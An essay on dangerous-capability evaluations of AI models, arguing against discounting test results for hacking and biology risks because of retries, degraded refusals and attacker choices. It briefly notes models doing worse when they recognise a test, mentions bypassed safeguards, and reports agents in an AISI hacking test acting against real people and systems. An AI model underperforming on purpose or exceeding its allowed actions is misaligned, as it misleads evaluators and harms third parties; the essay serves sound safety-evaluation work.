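*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real biology research projects up to a decision point and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed and had not used it. A colleague with some expertise could supply such a hint, so the agents could score higher than 41% with help.

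A model may also do worse because it recognises the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this problem for uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. It suggests that a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results may reflect this kind of poor elicitation rather than lower capability.

Developers generally assess what a model can do separately from whether its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates these assessments in its guidance on cyber risks. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, after expert-led tests. In those tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them. One criterion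 for this level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards.

Developers often list unrealistic test conditions as a limitation without measuring their effect. Reflection, for example, tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not measure practical skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work.

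### The discounting argument

The argument for discounting test results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People misuse models under worse conditions than those of the test.
2. Worse conditions lower a model's performance.
3. Therefore, the real risk is lower than the test result suggests.

The main problem with the claim about conditions is that misusers can choose many of them. They can keep prompts short, start a new chat when a session goes wrong, replace a broken tool and pay for a full-precision service. They may also have advantages that the test did not allow. For example, the models in AISI's hardest range had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. A criminal group could spend months on a project and hire an expert to spot the model's mistakes.

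Defenders of the argument can reply that many people who would misuse a model are unskilled. In a laboratory trial of novices by the nonprofit Active Site, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image, although a photo can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But METR (2026), which drew lessons from that trial, warns that people could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Poor conditions therefore offer some protection against an unskilled person working alone soon after a model's release, but much less against a capable group a year later.

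Worse conditions usually lower performance, but the losses can shrink quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, handled very long inputs much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a discount for long inputs based on the older model would already be too large. Some weaknesses have lasted longer. One misleading document could still ruin most of GPT-5.4's answers, and a company might exploit this by planting false files for an intruder to find. But anyone relying on such a weakness has to test it again with each new model.

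Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't establish how much lower the risk is. A large fall in performance can reduce risk only slightly if someone misusing the model can try again, and risk can even rise if the same conditions weaken the model's safeguards.

### What retries do to a discount

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 40% of attempts under test conditions and in 10% under real ones. Its retention is 25%, which sounds reassuring. If p is the chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

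1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model makes 20 independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once is nearly 100% when each attempt has a 40% chance of success, and 88% when each has a 10% chance. A fourfold fall in the success rate per attempt therefore lowers the overall chance of success by only about an eighth.

If the first failure is final, because the attacker is caught or has used up the only materials, the chance of success falls from 40% to 10%, the full fourfold. Many cases lie in between. Let q be the chance that a failure ends the whole project, and let r = (1 − p)(1 − q), the chance that an attempt fails but the misuser can continue. The chance of success within n attempts is then:

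p × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

| What a failure costs | 40% per attempt | 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly 100% | 88% |
| 1 in 20 failures ends the project | 93% | 66% |
| Half of failures end the project | 57% | 18% |
| Every failure ends the project | 40% | 10% |

These figures assume a limit of 20 attempts. They show that detecting failed attempts can lower the risk as much as making each attempt harder.

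Real attempts are not fully independent. In METR's software tests, for example, GPT-5 completed some tasks every time and failed others every time. If a 10% success rate means that an attack always works on one target in ten and never works on the other nine, repeating it on one target leaves the chance of success at 10%. But an attacker who doesn't care which target they hit can try 20 different ones and again have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

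### Safeguards can degrade too

Models perform somewhat worse when their safeguards are bypassed, but the strongest models lose little performance. Refusal can also degrade, as it did in some compressed models, and this is a more serious problem for the discounting argument.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests under good conditions and succeeds at 60% of those it accepts. A harmful request then leads to harm 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.60). If worse conditions lower the refusal rate to 70% and the success rate to 40%, a harmful request leads to harm 12% of the time (0.30 × 0.40). The risk from each request is four times as high, even though the model's success rate has fallen by a third.

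Retries matter here as well. OpenAI reports that, on a set of tests that try to get round its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 20 requests would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be much lower, because similar requests will tend to fail for the same reason and because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Failed attempts can therefore lead to restrictions that someone running an open model on their own computer would not face.

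### Hacking with and without defenders

In spring 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". Both simulated small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to the network. AISI reported in May that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts.

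Even at a modest success rate of three in ten, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. The true rate is very uncertain, since three successes in ten attempts is compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%.

There were good reasons to discount these results. AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. "The Last Ones" also contained a weak route that its designers had planted. With advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time.

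GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the discount that seemed reasonable in April had therefore disappeared by December, at least for these two models.

Zero Energy still differed from a real company's network in some ways. It had automated security controls but no team watching the network, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

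There is little evidence about active defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company has an interest in this result because it is promoting its own defence technology. The wide range suggests that no single downward adjustment to test results would suit every defended network.

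Defenders help a particular company more than they reduce the total number of successful attacks. Suppose they cut an attacker's chance of breaking into a company from 90% to 30% and end the attack after one failure. Each company is then a third as likely to be breached. But an attacker who tries 20 similar companies once each will still almost certainly get into at least one.

A security team cannot interrupt the search for flaws in software that anyone can download, because an attacker can run the search privately and repeat it as often as the budget allows. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Lowering a capability estimate to account for active defenders would make sense when the attacker uses such a flaw against a live network, but not while the model is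 looking for it.

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports. It did so without waiting for tests with human defenders.

### What Mythos added in practice

A test score can overstate a model's practical effect even if the model's performance doesn't degrade. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of hacking ability. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw.

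The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

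Results from curl, a widely used piece of software, support this view. After its maintainers had reportedly run several AI tools on the code, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is only one case, and curl is unusually well tested, so it doesn't show that the model would add little elsewhere.

The curl case is no evidence that real conditions impaired Mythos. Curl may have had few flaws left to find, and older tools had already set a high standard. To estimate added risk, testers therefore need to know what people could already do without the new model. A robustness discount doesn't measure this, because it compares the same model's performance under two conditions.

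Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people had less checking to do. A count of flaws would not measure these practical benefits.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biology provides the clearest example of high test scores that did not carry over to practice. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the Active Site trial to test whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

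One study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

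Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and skilled forecasters to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasts were about 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group.

The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

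Participants could try each task as often as they liked, so these results already include retries. But cells take days to grow, so in eight weeks participants had time for far fewer attempts than a hacker could make. Slow, costly failures are a barrier in laboratory work, although a lower one for someone who has a year. The participants also worked four hours a day without expert help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

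The gains appear larger for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

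*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the chats and notebooks of the Active Site participants. It finds a cause for the result other than a lack of practical skill, which many people take to be the main obstacle. In one task, people had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, which would put the success rate of the hands-on step at up to 41%.

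The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice. 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they give better answers to badly written questions. A discount based on the 2025 trial could be too large for current models, but only a new trial can show by how much. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

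### Why a discount does not transfer

Testing a dangerous skill under bad conditions is expensive and sometimes risky. A shortcut would be to measure how much a model's score on ordinary programming tasks drops under those conditions, then assume its hacking score drops by the same proportion. For example, if a model keeps 80% of its programming score under bad conditions and solves 60% of hacking tasks under good ones, we would expect it to solve 48% of hacking tasks under bad ones.

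This calculation assumes that all skills degrade together, but the evidence mostly suggests they degrade separately. A model might therefore keep 30% of its hacking score or nearly all of it. For the same reason, a discount for hacking may not apply to biology, and a discount for finding software flaws may not apply to getting past a security team.

Expert help is also more valuable when losses are concentrated in specific skills. Suppose a harmful project has three stages, and bad conditions leave the model with 95% of its usual success rate on planning, 90% on research and 40% on carrying out the plan. If success at each stage is independent, the model keeps 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 34%, of its usual success rate on the whole project. If a human expert takes over the last stage and does it as well as the model does under good conditions, that figure rises to 86%. A misuser with a skilled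 partner could therefore avoid most of the loss, which a discount measured on the model alone would not reflect.

### Reporting a ceiling, a profile and the number of attempts

A better evaluation would report three results separately: the model's ceiling, its performance under named conditions and the number of attempts behind each figure.

To estimate the most a model can do, testers would switch off its safeguards, tune the prompts and tools to it, and let an expert help it. They would also report how much they spent and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, the result is weak evidence that the model can't do better.

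They would then measure the effect of each condition with a paired design and baseline reruns. For hacking, the conditions could include an active security team, a smaller budget, a novice user and normal safeguards. For an open model, they should also include compressed versions and attempts to remove the safeguards. Invented results for a cyber range might look like this, with 20 attempts under each condition:

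| Condition | Successes | Plausible success rate per attempt | Estimated chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conditions found | 16 of 20 | 56–94% | Nearly 100% |
| Smaller budget | 10 of 20 | 27–73% | Nearly 100% |
| Active security team | 4 of 20 | 6–44% | 99% |
| Normal safeguards | 1 of 20 | 0.1–25% | 64% |

The figures in the last column are correct only if attempts are independent and a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. Those assumptions are clearly wrong when a security team is active, so the report would need to include how often a failed attempt led to the attacker's removal. It should also show whether the failures were spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few.

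Published tests already vary in how many attempts they allow, which makes their results hard to compare. The appendix to Epoch AI's review lists benchmarks that score a model on one attempt, others that count a success in any of 8 or 12 attempts, and OpenAI's cyber ranges, which allow 16. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% with one attempt and about 81% with 16. Test conditions also vary in other ways. For example, one benchmark of attacks on real software leaves standard protections on, while another turns them off.

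### Cost and false reassurance

Repeating hacking tests is fairly cheap, at least when each attempt costs a few hundred dollars, but measuring a rare success rate takes many attempts. In the invented results, one success in 20 with safeguards on is compatible with a chance of anywhere from 3% to nearly 100% of at least one success in 20 attempts. Estimating a 5% success rate to within about 2 percentage points would take around 450 attempts, which at $168 each comes to about $77,000 for one condition on one range. People also have to design the range, and testers would have to pay an active security team for every attempt.

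Laboratory trials are slower. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such work can take months to plan and run. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers use between trials. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

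Realistic test conditions can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people and systems. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Testers may therefore have to leave out some of the conditions that matter most.

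The more serious objection is that people will quote the lowest number. A developer under pressure to release a model could point to 4 successes in 20 against defenders and ignore the 16 in 20 without them. Readers might also assume that the listed conditions cover everything an attacker could try. The Active Site trial carries a similar risk, since readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of no effect.

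Developers could guard against this by basing a model's danger rating only on its ceiling, and using the results under worse conditions to decide which defences to strengthen. If an active security team sharply reduces the model's success, for example, companies have a reason to pay for one, but the model's rating would stay the same.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the developer can correct it. If a company serves a model from its own computers and a later trial shows that the risk is higher than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can keep looking for conditions that improve the model's performance for as long as they like.
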